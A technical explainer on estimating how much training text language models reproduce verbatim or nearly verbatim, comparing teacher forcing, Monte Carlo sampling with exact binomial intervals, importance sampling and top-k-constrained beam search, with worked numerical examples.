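# Beam search and Monte Carlo sampling as ways to measure extractable training data in language models

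## What is measured: the probability of reproducing a training passage

Training-data extraction is the recovery of a language model's training text from its output. Large language models are trained on huge collections of web pages, books, code and e-mail, and a model can sometimes reproduce passages of that material word for word when a user supplies the words that came just before. Researchers take this as a sign of memorization, meaning that the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) hold specific training text in some form. Extraction raises privacy and copyright concerns because training data can contain personal details and protected books and articles. Developers also report extraction rates when they release new models.

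Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a natural measure of extraction is the probability that a model, given the opening of a training passage, will continue with the rest of it. One short calculation gives this probability if only an exact continuation counts, but the calculation becomes impractically long if small differences are allowed, so researchers use two substitutes. Monte Carlo sampling draws many continuations at random and counts the ones that match. Beam search looks for the most likely continuations and adds up the probabilities of the ones that match. Both methods approximate the same probability, which must be defined precisely before they can be compared.

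### From scores to a next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Llama 1, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the process with the longer sequence.

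The decoding scheme is the rule that turns scores into the distribution for the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Top-k decoding keeps the *k* most likely tokens, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Suppose five tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. With *k* = 2, the last three get probability zero, and dividing the first two by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.625 and 0.375. With *k* = 1, top-k decoding is the same as greedy decoding. Temperature is a constant that divides all scores before the softmax, which sharpens or flattens the distribution. The main extraction studies leave it at 1 and use *k* = 40.

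When tokens are sampled only from the 40 most likely at each step, a continuation has probability zero if any of its tokens falls outside the top 40, however likely the others are. The probability of reproducing a passage therefore depends on both the model and the decoding scheme.

### The standard test and its blind spots

The usual test is called discoverable extraction. A tester takes a 100-token passage from the training data and splits it into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token target suffix. The model receives the prefix and generates 50 tokens by greedy decoding. If all 50 match the target suffix, the passage counts as extracted. Repeating this test over thousands of passages gives an extraction rate.

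Prefix and suffix lengths vary between studies. Some use 32 tokens for each, and others use prefixes of up to 500 tokens. The suffix has to be long enough to rule out coincidence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, as the field's minimum, because a shorter match may just be a stock phrase that any good model of English would predict.

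The test takes little compute and is repeatable, but its only result is a yes or no. Under greedy decoding, one continuation has probability 1 and every other has probability 0, according to the formal definitions in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026). So a passage that the model would reproduce one time in six under ordinary sampling can get the same "no" as a passage that it would never reproduce.

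Greedy decoding can miss a training passage that sampling would sometimes produce. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) trace one such case token by token in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, published at the computational-linguistics conference NAACL in 2025. The model is Pythia 12B, which the research group EleutherAI trained on a public text collection, the Pile. For each of the first 36 tokens of the target suffix, the model ranked the correct token first. It ranked the correct 37th token second, so greedy decoding chose a different token and never returned to the target. Given the correct 37th token, the model would have ranked every remaining target token first. Under top-k decoding, the model produces the full target suffix with probability 16.2%. The target as a whole was more likely than the greedy continuation, even though its 37th token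 was less likely than the one greedy decoding chose.

Other misses in the same paper look very small. In a Wikipedia article on a Polish village, greedy decoding places the village south-west of a neighbouring one instead of east. In another article, it has a Japanese handball player competing in the 1984 Olympics instead of the 1988 Olympics. Sampling would have produced the exact suffixes with probabilities of 9.74% and 9.09%.

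The handball case fails for two reasons. Greedy decoding follows only one of the possible continuations, and the exact-match requirement excludes an output that is nearly identical to the training text. Computing the probability of the exact suffix solves the first problem. The second is harder to solve because it requires a looser definition of a match.

### Verbatim probability

The verbatim probability of a passage *z*, written p_z, is the probability that the model, given the prefix, produces exactly the target suffix. If the suffix consists of the tokens s₁ to s₅₀, then

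p_z = P(s₁ | prefix) × P(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × P(s₅₀ | prefix, s₁, …, s₄₉)

where each factor is the probability of the next token under the chosen decoding scheme. Programs add the logarithms of the factors rather than multiplying the factors themselves, which avoids rounding errors with very small numbers.

The product of fifty such factors can be small even when each factor is close to 1. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a suffix in which every token has a probability of 90%. The whole suffix then has a probability of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Small values of p_z thus still reflect very confident predictions. The main studies count a passage as extractable once p_z reaches 0.001, which requires a geometric mean of about 87% per token. They check this cut-off against text the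 models never saw.

The tester can compute p_z without generating any text. Each factor is the probability of a suffix token given the tokens before it, and the tester already knows those tokens from the passage. The tester runs the model once over all 100 tokens, which gives scores for every possible next token at each position. The tester then applies the decoding scheme to these scores, finds the probability of each of the 50 suffix tokens, and multiplies these probabilities. This is called teacher forcing, because the model is given the true text at every step, regardless of what it would have chosen. If any suffix token falls outside the top 40, p_z is zero and the calculation can stop.

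Hayes and colleagues fed the passage in one token at a time; the 2025 study of books replaced this with the single pass. The single pass processes almost the same number of tokens as the greedy test (100 against 99), but it takes less time because the model handles all positions in parallel instead of generating tokens one by one. With the stored scores, trying another value of *k*, another temperature or another boundary between prefix and suffix requires redoing only some arithmetic.

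Hayes and colleagues had Pythia 6.9B generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages from the Pile, and found that exact matches occurred as often as the calculated probabilities implied. Neither sampling nor search is needed for exact matches, because teacher forcing gives the exact probability with less computation than either.

### Repeated attempts, and what greedy decoding misses

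A probability per attempt translates directly into a number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p_z, it fails with probability 1 − p_z, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ. At least one success in *n* tries therefore has probability

1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ

Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if this quantity is at least *p*. Solving for *n* gives the number of tries needed:

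n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

With a fair coin, the chance of at least one head is 75% after two flips and 99.9% after ten. For the Pythia passage above, with p_z = 16.2%, the chance of reproducing the suffix at least once is better than even after four tries and 99.9% after forty. Counting repeated tries makes sense because real users can repeat a prompt, and someone looking for a phone number or a card number can often check each candidate by other means. Hayes and colleagues decline to recommend values of *n* and *p* because a risk that is tolerable for a generic phrase may be intolerable for personal data.

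The main experiment used 10,000 passages from the Enron e-mails, part of the Pile, with *k* = 40. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. The highest rates that repeated sampling could reach were 9.04% and 16.07%, respectively. On this evidence, greedy decoding undercounts by a factor of about seven for the smaller model and five for the larger. The gap in percentage points grows with model size, from 7.74 to 13.

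Given unlimited tries, any passage with a probability above zero will eventually be generated, so the maximum rate is the share of passages whose p_z is above zero. (For Pythia 2.8B, roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 suffixes have probability zero under top-k decoding, which is consistent with its maximum rate.) The factor of seven therefore compares one greedy attempt with an unlimited number of random ones. With fewer tries, the greedy rate can be higher. Sampling from Pythia 2.8B overtakes it only after 17 tries if "extractable" means at least a 50% chance of success, and only after 169 if it means a 99.9% chance. For example, if every token of a 50-token suffix is the model's most likely choice, with a probability of 95% each, greedy decoding reproduces the suffix every time, but a single random draw does so with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. A greedy rate can therefore overstate the risk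 when a user tries only once or twice.

Greedy rates can also put models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size also trained on the Pile. At the same *p*, however, GPT-Neo 1.3B had the higher rate for every number of tries. The measured rate also depends on the decoding scheme. With one try and *p* = 0.1, sampling with *k* = 2 extracted about 1.5% of the Enron passages from Pythia 2.8B, while *k* = 40 extracted less than the 1.3% extracted by greedy decoding. With more tries, *k* = 40 extracted more than *k* = 2 because it allows target tokens that *k* = 2 excludes.

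With enough tries, a model might produce by chance text that it never memorized. To test this, Hayes and colleagues ran Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 e-mails from a spam collection outside its training data. After 500,000 tries, with *p* = 0.9, the extraction rate was 0.3% for the unseen e-mails and 4.4% for Enron. Spam is not an ideal substitute for office correspondence, but a gap that large is hard to explain by style alone.

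Other studies support the general finding. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), reports that Tiwari and Suh found random decoding to nearly double the risk of leakage compared with greedy decoding. This increase is much smaller than the factor of seven, so that factor does not hold in every case. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues reran the Enron experiment for small Pythia models and replicated the results. They also found a small bug in the original code, which left out the special token that should open every input, so the published percentages were measured without it.

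### Two ways to count differences

To accept inexact matches, a tester needs a distance between two token sequences and an edit tolerance ε, the largest distance at which a continuation still counts as a match. Two distances are commonly used. The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other.

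They part ways when text shifts. Suppose, treating each word as one token, that the model opens with an extra "then" and otherwise reproduces the target perfectly. Since both sequences have the same length, the extra word pushes the last one off the end:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target suffix | he | closed | the | door | and | left |
| Continuation | then | he | closed | the | door | and |

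Every position differs, so the Hamming distance is 6, the maximum. The Levenshtein distance is 2, because deleting "then" and adding "left" at the end turns one sequence into the other. In a 50-token suffix, the same kind of error could give a Hamming distance of up to 50, but the Levenshtein distance would still be 2, which is much closer to how a reader would judge the difference.

For sequences of equal length, the Levenshtein distance is never greater than the Hamming distance, because Levenshtein distance also allows substitutions. At a tolerance of 0 or 1, both distances allow the same continuations, since a single insertion or deletion would change the length. At a tolerance of 2 or more, Levenshtein distance can allow more.

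### Near-verbatim mass

A tolerance is easy to add to the greedy test: generate the one greedy continuation, measure its distance from the target suffix, and accept it if the distance is at most ε. That catches the handball player, but the answer is still a bare yes or no. The probabilistic version asks for the near-verbatim mass, the total probability of all continuations within the tolerance:

near-verbatim mass = Σ P(v | prefix), summed over every continuation v whose distance from the target suffix is at most ε

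A single draw yields exactly one continuation, so the probabilities of different continuations add up. The sum includes the probability of the exact suffix. When ε = 0, this is the only term, so the mass equals p_z. As ε grows, the mass never decreases.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the other terms can matter, using a passage of *The Great Gatsby* tested on Llama 1 13B. The greedy continuation has a probability of 0.1477 but differs slightly from the book, so the passage fails the standard test. The exact suffix has a probability of 0.1431, and a third continuation, also nearly identical to the book, has 0.0671. These three add up to 0.3579, so the model produces the passage, give or take a few tokens, in more than a third of attempts. Verbatim probability counts only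 the exact suffix, which is about 40% of that total.

The number of terms makes this calculation difficult, because each near match would need its own teacher-forcing pass. One pass gives predictions only along the true text. Changing one token changes the context for every later prediction, so the model has to compute those predictions again.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a suffix of 50, a single substitution can replace any of the 50 tokens with any of 31,999 others. Including the exact suffix, that makes 1,599,951 continuations. Two substitutions can occur at 1,225 pairs of positions, with 31,999² choices for each pair, which brings the total to about 1.25 × 10¹². (Hayes and colleagues mistakenly give 39,200,000 for two substitutions because they multiplied 1,225 by 32,000 without squaring the second number.) A machine that scored 10,000 continuations a second would need about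 four years for this one passage. The main experiments on near-verbatim extraction allow five edits, which gives more than 10²⁸ continuations under the Hamming distance and even more under the Levenshtein distance.

Top-k decoding reduces these numbers, since at most 40 tokens are possible at any step. Fewer than two million continuations with two or fewer substitutions can then have a probability above zero, but with five substitutions the upper limit is about 2 × 10¹⁴. Nearly all of these continuations have negligible probability. Replacing "the" with "jazz" in a famous sentence, an example from Cooper and colleagues' study of near-verbatim extraction, gives a result within one edit of the original that is very unlikely to be generated. If a model has memorized the passage, a small number of continuations may account for most of the probability. Random sampling generates them in proportion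 to their probability, while a search can target them directly.

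## Estimating near-verbatim mass by random sampling

Random sampling avoids having to list every near match. Hayes and colleagues set out the procedure for the Hamming distance, and Cooper and colleagues, in their study of near-verbatim extraction, applied it with the Levenshtein distance. It has four steps:

1. Choose the decoding scheme, the distance, the edit tolerance ε and the number of draws, M.
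2. Give the model the prefix and sample 50 tokens. Return to the bare prefix and sample again, with fresh randomness, until there are M continuations.
3. Measure the distance of each continuation from the target suffix, and count it as a hit if the distance is at most ε.
4. Divide the number of hits by M.

If 12 of 1,000 continuations are hits, the estimated near-verbatim mass is 0.012. The method needs only the text the model produces, so it works on a model behind a web interface if the tester knows the decoding settings. A tester who stores the continuations can later apply a different tolerance or distance to them without generating more.

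The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure approaches the true value. The near-verbatim mass p is by definition the total probability of all continuations within the tolerance, so each draw is a hit with probability p. If a hit scores 1 and a miss scores 0, the expected score of a draw is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, and the average of M such scores also has expected value p.

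This holds for any M, even M = 1, so one draw per passage can be enough for a corpus average. But a single estimate can be far from the true mass. With 20 draws, the only possible estimates are 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on. If the true mass is 0.0005, every one of these is badly wrong, although the estimates are correct on average.

### Finding a match and measuring its probability

Getting at least one hit takes far fewer draws than measuring the mass accurately. If the tester will accept a probability δ of missing every time, the formula for repeated attempts from the previous section becomes

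M ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − p)

For a 95% chance of a hit, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3. Since −ln(1 − p) is close to p when p is small, the tester needs about 3/p draws. Raising the chance of a hit to 99.5% takes less than twice as many draws. At a mass of 0.001, the number goes from 2,995 to 5,296.

Measuring the mass depends on how much the estimate varies from one run to the next. A single score of 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), so the average of M independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/M. The standard error, the typical size of the error, is the square root of that. A fixed standard error would mean little here, because an error of 0.005 is trivial for a mass of 0.5 and enormous for a mass of 0.001. The useful target is a relative error η, the standard error as a fraction of p:

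√(p(1 − p)/M) ≤ ηp, which gives M ≥ (1 − p)/(η²p)

| Near-verbatim mass | Draws for a 95% chance of a hit | Draws for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 99,900 |

Sampling therefore needs few draws for strongly memorized passages and many for those near the extraction threshold of 0.001. Llama 1 13B reproduces the *Great Gatsby* passage in the previous section nearly verbatim in more than a third of attempts, so fewer than 200 draws give a relative error of 10%. A passage at the threshold needs about 100,000 draws for the same error, and each draw generates 50 tokens.

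The draw counts in the last column give a relative standard error of 10%, so about a third of estimates will miss the true mass by more than 10%. A 95% chance of landing within 10% requires about 3.84 times as many draws, or roughly 384,000 at the threshold. Reducing the relative error from 10% to 1% requires 100 times as many draws.

Cooper and colleagues show how slowly the estimate converges on another *Gatsby* passage, using Llama 2 7B and a tolerance of five edits. The passage's near-verbatim mass is about 0.01. After 30 draws, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to above 0.10, so the data were consistent with both no extraction and extraction in one attempt out of ten. The estimate settled only after thousands of draws. At this mass, a tester who stops after 20 draws will see no hits 82% of the time.

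### Reporting the uncertainty

The tester should report an interval along with the share of hits, because the share alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. The textbook interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) to treat the estimate as normally distributed. This interval fails when there are few hits. With no hits, for example, the calculated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 and wrongly implies that extraction is impossible.

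The same fault affects other evaluations of language models. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found in simulations that such intervals contained the true value much less often than they should on small samples. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, does not help, because resampling a set of misses yields only misses. In the simulations of *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), bootstrap intervals for yes-or-no data contained the true value 82.5% of the time overall, and only 69.4% of the time with 15 observations. The Wilson interval, an approximation designed for such data, contained it 95.3% of the time overall and 95.6% with 15 observations.

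Several hundred samples are too few to estimate the mass of rare matches precisely. Relative precision depends on the number of hits, and at a mass of 0.001, even a thousand draws produce only one hit on average.

The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, avoids the normal approximation. Its lower end is the mass at which the probability of getting at least the observed number of hits is 2.5%. Its upper end is the mass at which the probability of getting at most that number is 2.5%. For any fixed M, the interval contains the true mass at least 95% of the time, whatever that mass is.

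This guarantee makes the interval somewhat wide, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. Those are reasonable for a benchmark score, but the exact interval is safer for deciding whether a passage exceeds a threshold close to zero. In the 2026 simulations, the Wilson interval's coverage fell to 90.8% in the worst case.

Ten hits in 10,000 draws give an estimate of 0.001 and an exact interval from 0.00048 to 0.0018. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to show how rough an estimate can be even after 10,000 draws. (The paper misprints the upper end as 0.00018, which is below the estimate itself.) The interval contains the extraction threshold of 0.001, so the tester cannot tell whether the passage is above or below it. With 10,000 draws, the whole interval would fall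 below the threshold only with three hits or fewer, and above it only with 18 or more.

Zero hits do not show that the mass is zero. They do, however, set an upper limit on it. The largest mass that would still produce M misses in a row with a probability of 5% satisfies (1 − p)ᴹ = 0.05, so the 95% upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/M) ≈ 3/M

This is the detection formula read in the other direction. Twenty misses leave any mass up to 0.139 possible, which is 139 times the threshold. To bring the limit down to 0.001 takes 2,995 misses. (Software that prints a two-sided 95% interval gives an upper end of about 3.7/M, because it allows only 2.5% for error on that side.)

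When the near-verbatim mass is far below 1/M, plain sampling provides almost no information about its size. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the estimate is then nearly always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

### Small samples and the extraction threshold

With 20 draws, counting a passage as extractable if its share of hits is above 0.001 is the same as counting every passage with at least one hit. The smallest estimate above zero is 1/20, or 0.05, which is 50 times the threshold.

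A passage with a true mass of 0.0005, half the threshold, has a 1% chance of producing a hit in 20 draws. Because extraction studies test thousands of passages, even this small chance can produce many false positives. Suppose that 9,900 passages have a mass of 0.0005 and another 100 have a mass of 0.05. The rule would flag about 99 of the first group and 64 of the second, so most of the passages counted as extractable would be below the threshold. It would also miss about 36 of the 100 passages whose mass is 50 times the threshold.

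A confidence interval does not correct this by itself. One hit in 20 draws gives an exact 95% interval from 0.0013 to 0.249, which lies entirely above 0.001. The 95% guarantee applies to a passage that the tester chose before seeing any results. Among thousands of passages, the few intervals that lie entirely above the true mass all belong to passages with hits, and those are the passages the tester selects. The tester can correct this by drawing a second, independent batch for the flagged passages and estimating their mass from that batch alone.

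Small samples also distort estimates of the probability of at least one near match in *n* attempts. Substituting the estimated mass for p in 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives a biased result, even though the estimated mass is unbiased, because the function is curved. For a mass of 0.0005, the true chance of a near match in 1,000 attempts is 39%. An estimate from 20 draws is 0% if there are no hits and practically 100% otherwise, so it averages about 1%.

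Hayes and colleagues advise drawing more than *n* continuations when *n* is small. At least *n* draws also allow an unbiased estimate, which is the share of all possible groups of *n* draws that contain at least one hit. If h of the M draws are hits, this share is 1 − C(M − h, n)/C(M, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

### Stopping after a fixed number of hits

The tester needs to know p to choose M from the formula for relative error, but the expected number of hits required is nearly the same for all small values of p. At a relative error of 10%, a mass of 0.01 requires 9,900 draws and a mass of 0.001 requires 99,900, and both produce about 100 hits on average. The tester can therefore keep drawing until there are *r* hits and record the total number of draws, N. Statisticians call this inverse binomial sampling.

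With *r* = 100, the relative error is about 10% or less at any mass, and the average number of draws is *r*/p, which is 200 for a mass of 0.5 and 100,000 for a mass of 0.001. A tester who used a fixed M large enough for a mass of 0.001 would make 100,000 draws for every passage.

Because sampling always ends on a hit, *r*/N is too high on average, while (*r* − 1)/(N − 1) is unbiased for *r* of 2 or more. The bias in *r*/N is negligible at 100 hits but severe at one. If the true mass is 0.001, a tester who stops at the first hit and reports 1/N will report 0.0069 on average, almost seven times the true value. The lower end of the exact interval is still the usual one for *r* hits in N draws, but the upper end is the one for *r* − 1 hits in N − 1 draws.

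A greater risk is that sampling may never stop, since a passage with no near-verbatim mass never produces a hit, so the tester has to set a maximum number of draws. If a passage reaches the maximum with fewer than *r* hits, the ordinary exact interval for that number of draws still applies. Most passages in a typical corpus will reach the maximum, which limits the saving. In the Enron experiment with Pythia 2.8B, about nine out of ten suffixes had a verbatim probability of zero, though some of those may have had near matches.

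A tester who only needs to know whether a passage meets the threshold can drop any passage that produces no hit in its first 2,995 draws. This will miss 5% of passages with a mass of exactly 0.001.

If the tester recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every draw and stops as soon as it clears the threshold, the error rate can rise above 5%, because each check is another chance for a false result. The tester has to fix the stopping rule in advance and use an interval designed for that rule.

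### Importance sampling

Plain sampling wastes most of its draws when matches are rare. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, called the proposal, that produces matches more often, and then corrects for the difference. Let P(v) be the probability of continuation *v* under the model and decoding scheme of interest, and Q(v) its probability under the proposal. The estimate is

(1/M) × Σ P(v)/Q(v), summed over the hits among M draws from the proposal

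Each match v is weighted by P(v)/Q(v). The estimate is unbiased because v is sampled with probability Q(v), so its expected contribution is P(v).

Suppose the model produces only one near match, with probability 0.001, and the proposal produces it with probability 0.2. Each hit then has a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005. About 20 of 100 draws will be hits, which gives an estimate of 20 × 0.005/100 = 0.001, the correct mass. The relative error is 20%, and plain sampling would need about 25,000 draws to match it.

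The method has worked well on a similar problem. Angell and colleagues estimated how often five safety-trained models would give a harmful answer to a fixed request. They built proposals by adding a vector to the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They chose the vector's strength and other settings using a tenth of the requests. Estimates from 1,000 weighted draws generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain draws, and they report an overall saving of 10 to 20 times.

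The comparison can confirm only the larger probabilities, because it left out requests for which the 10,000 plain draws produced no harmful answer. The paper also reports estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which are too small to check with 10,000 draws.

Wu and Hilton tested smaller probabilities against a much larger reference sample. They estimated how often a random prompt would lead a small model to output a particular next token, with the model always choosing the most likely token. The true probabilities, measured on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts, lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. With a budget of 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, importance sampling gave better estimates than either plain sampling or methods that extrapolated from the model's internal values. Wu and Hilton warn that importance sampling will probably fail if the search finds no example of the rare output. Extraction is easier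 in this respect because the tester already has the target suffix, so a simple proposal distribution could raise the probability of the correct next token at each step.

Importance sampling can still go wrong without any visible sign. Suppose the example above has a second near match, with a probability of 0.004 under the model but only 0.0001 under the proposal. The true mass is now 0.005. In 99% of runs of 100 draws, the second match does not appear, and the tester reports about 0.001 with a small standard error. In the remaining 1%, it appears with a weight of 40 and raises the estimate to about 0.4. The average over many runs is still correct, but nearly every run gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of five. A proposal that steers too closely towards the exact suffix creates this risk because it rarely draws other near matches.

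The estimate is also biased if the proposal can never produce some of the matches that the model can produce. With top-k decoding, excluding even one of the model's 40 permitted tokens from the proposal can cause this bias. Angell and colleagues avoid it by mixing the model's own probabilities into the proposal at every token. This keeps every continuation possible, but the weights can still become very large over 50 tokens. If the model's probabilities make up half of the mixture, the only general limit on a weight is 2⁵⁰.

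A tighter safeguard is to choose once per continuation whether to draw from the model or from the proposal. If the tester chooses each half the time and calculates the importance weights from the combined distribution, no weight can exceed 2. The drawback is that half the draws come from the model itself. In either version, the tester needs the probability of each hit under both distributions, so the method requires access to the model's scores. Changing the model's activations also requires access to its parameters.

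Another approach breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) uses it to estimate how often random prompts lead to extremely long or repetitive answers. The method samples prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers, generates variations of them, and repeats with a stricter cut-off. If a tenth of the cases pass each of three stages, the final probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, and no stage has to measure anything rarer than one in ten. In four comparisons with plain sampling, the average of five runs fell inside the exact 95% interval.

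For extraction, each stage could require a smaller distance from the target suffix, and the method would vary the continuation instead of the prompt. Two difficulties are likely. Edit distances are whole numbers, so ties would be common, and Eshra and colleagues note that tied scores can bias the estimate at each stage. There may also be few continuations at intermediate distances, because a model that has memorized a passage tends either to stay close to the text or to diverge from it completely.

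## Bounding near-verbatim mass by beam search

Beam search builds a list of likely continuations and computes the probability of each one. Adding the probabilities of those that match the target suffix gives a lower bound on the near-verbatim mass. The search is deterministic, so one run per passage is enough. Cooper and colleagues adapted the method to extraction in their ICML 2026 study of near-verbatim matches.

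### Ordinary beam search

Bruce Lowerre introduced beam search in 1976 in the HARPY speech-recognition system, and it later became a standard way to generate text with language models. It searches for the continuation with the highest overall probability. Greedy decoding often misses that continuation, and comparing all continuations is infeasible because 50 steps with 40 possible tokens each give about 10⁸⁰ of them.

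Beam search lies between these extremes. It keeps several partial continuations, or paths, and extends all of them one token at a time. The number of paths it keeps is the beam width, B. Each step has three parts:

1. For every path, the model computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary as the next token.
2. The search makes a new path for each of these tokens. The new path's probability is the old path's probability times the token's.
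3. The search keeps the B most likely new paths and discards the rest.

After the last step, the search returns the B paths that remain. With B = 1, this is greedy decoding. A wider beam allows a path to include a token other than the most likely one, as long as the whole path still ranks among the B most likely. The search can still miss the most likely continuation because it never revisits discarded paths.

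Beam search tends to return several versions of nearly the same text. This is a drawback for users who want varied answers, but it suits testers looking for near copies of one suffix.

### Beam search under top-k decoding

Ordinary beam search ranks continuations by the model's full distribution. A continuation can rank high there and still contain a token outside the top 40, in which case top-k decoding would never produce it. Top-k-constrained beam search (k-CBS), the version that Cooper and colleagues developed, uses the probabilities of top-k decoding throughout. With B = 20, *k* = 40 and a 50-token suffix, it works as follows:

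1. Run the model on the prefix to get scores for the first new token. The only path at this point is the prefix itself, with probability 1.
2. For each path, select the 40 tokens with the highest scores and rescale their probabilities to sum to one.
3. Extend the path by each of these tokens in turn, multiplying the path's probability by the token's rescaled probability.
4. If the extended paths now have 50 new tokens, return all of them and stop.
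5. Otherwise, remove every extended path that ends with the end-of-text token, which a model produces to finish its output.
6. Keep the 20 most likely of the remaining paths and discard the rest.
7. Run the model on the last token of each kept path to get scores for the next token, and return to step 2.

The first round has only the prefix to extend, so it produces 40 candidates. Every later round extends each of 20 paths with 40 alternative next tokens, producing 800 candidates. The search therefore returns up to B·k = 800 continuations, each with its probability. The tester measures each continuation's distance from the target suffix and adds up the probabilities of those within the tolerance.

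The search does not use the target suffix, so the tester can apply several distances and tolerances to the same 800 continuations. A variant of k-CBS also drops any path that can no longer end within the tolerance. This leaves more room in the beam for matches, but the tester has to choose the distance and the largest tolerance in advance. Unlike random sampling, k-CBS requires the model's scores at every step, so it does not work on a model that returns only text.

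### A three-step example

Suppose the target suffix has three tokens, top-k decoding allows two tokens at each step, and the beam width is 2. Call the target token at each step T and the alternative A. The probability of T is 0.8 at the first step, 0.7 at the second and 0.9 at the third, regardless of the earlier tokens (in a real model, it would depend on them). A continuation matches if it contains at most one A.

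The first step produces the paths T, with probability 0.8, and A, with probability 0.2, and both fit in the beam. The second step produces TT (0.56), TA (0.24), AT (0.14) and AA (0.06), and the search keeps TT and TA. The third step extends these two paths and returns all four results.

| Continuation | Probability | Mismatches | Match? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0.504 | 0 | yes | returned |
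| TAT | 0.216 | 1 | yes | returned |
| TTA | 0.056 | 1 | yes | returned |
| TAA | 0.024 | 2 | no | returned |
| ATT | 0.126 | 1 | yes | lost at step 2 |
| AAT | 0.054 | 2 | no | lost at step 2 |
| ATA | 0.014 | 2 | no | lost at step 2 |
| AAA | 0.006 | 3 | no | lost at step 2 |

The three matches that the search returns give a lower bound of 0.504 + 0.216 + 0.056 = 0.776. The true near-verbatim mass, which also includes ATT, is 0.902, so the bound recovers 86% of it. The search loses ATT when it discards the prefix AT, even though ATT is more likely than two of the continuations it returns. The four returned continuations, including the one that does not match, have a covered mass of 0.80.

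### Why the changes to beam search matter

Without rescaling, the probabilities would be too low. If the top 40 tokens hold 99% of the model's probability at every step, the product of 50 unscaled probabilities is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of the correct value. If they hold 95%, the product is 8% of the correct value.

Rescaling can also change which paths the search keeps. Suppose two paths each have a probability of 0.5. The first continues with a token whose unscaled probability is 0.50, and the top 40 tokens at that step total 0.70. The second continues with a token whose unscaled probability is 0.60, and the top 40 total 0.98. The second path ranks higher by unscaled probability, with 0.30 against 0.25. Under top-k decoding, the first ranks higher, with 0.5 × 0.50/0.70 = 0.357 against 0.5 × 0.60/0.98 = 0.306.

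k-CBS removes paths that end before the 50th token because they can never become 50-token matches. If they stayed, they could also keep their places in the beam until the end, since a finished path keeps its probability while the probabilities of the others fall with every new token. k-CBS allows an end-of-text token in the 50th position, where it causes neither problem.

The search has to remove finished paths after rescaling the probabilities. Suppose the rescaled probability of the end-of-text token is 0.3 and that of the target token is 0.6. Removing the finished path leaves the target path with the correct factor, 0.6. Banning the end-of-text token before rescaling would raise that factor to 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.857, and the resulting "lower bound" could be higher than the true mass.

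Skipping the last cut requires no extra model computation, because the model has already computed the probabilities of all 800 candidates. In the three-step example, a final cut to two continuations would leave only TTT and TAT and lower the bound from 0.776 to 0.720. Cooper and colleagues found that skipping the cut identifies only a few more extractable passages but can raise the bound for a single passage considerably.

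The same approach works for other decoding schemes that give a valid probability distribution. A temperature other than 1 changes the probabilities of the top 40 tokens but not which tokens they are. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, such as 90%. The number of tokens then varies from step to step and can become very large when the model spreads probability over many tokens. Cooper and colleagues describe a nucleus version of the search but did not test it.

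### Using a standard library

Hugging Face's *Generation* is the reference page for text generation in Transformers, a widely used software library. The library includes beam search, but several of its settings can make the results unsuitable for a bound:

| Setting | What it does | Problem for the bound |
|---|---|---|
| `do_sample` | With several beams, switches to a beam search that samples at random | Results change from run to run |
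| `top_k` | Defaults to 50 if the model's configuration file gives no value | The main studies use 40 |
| `renormalize_logits` | Rescales probabilities after filtering, but is off by default | Probabilities are too low |
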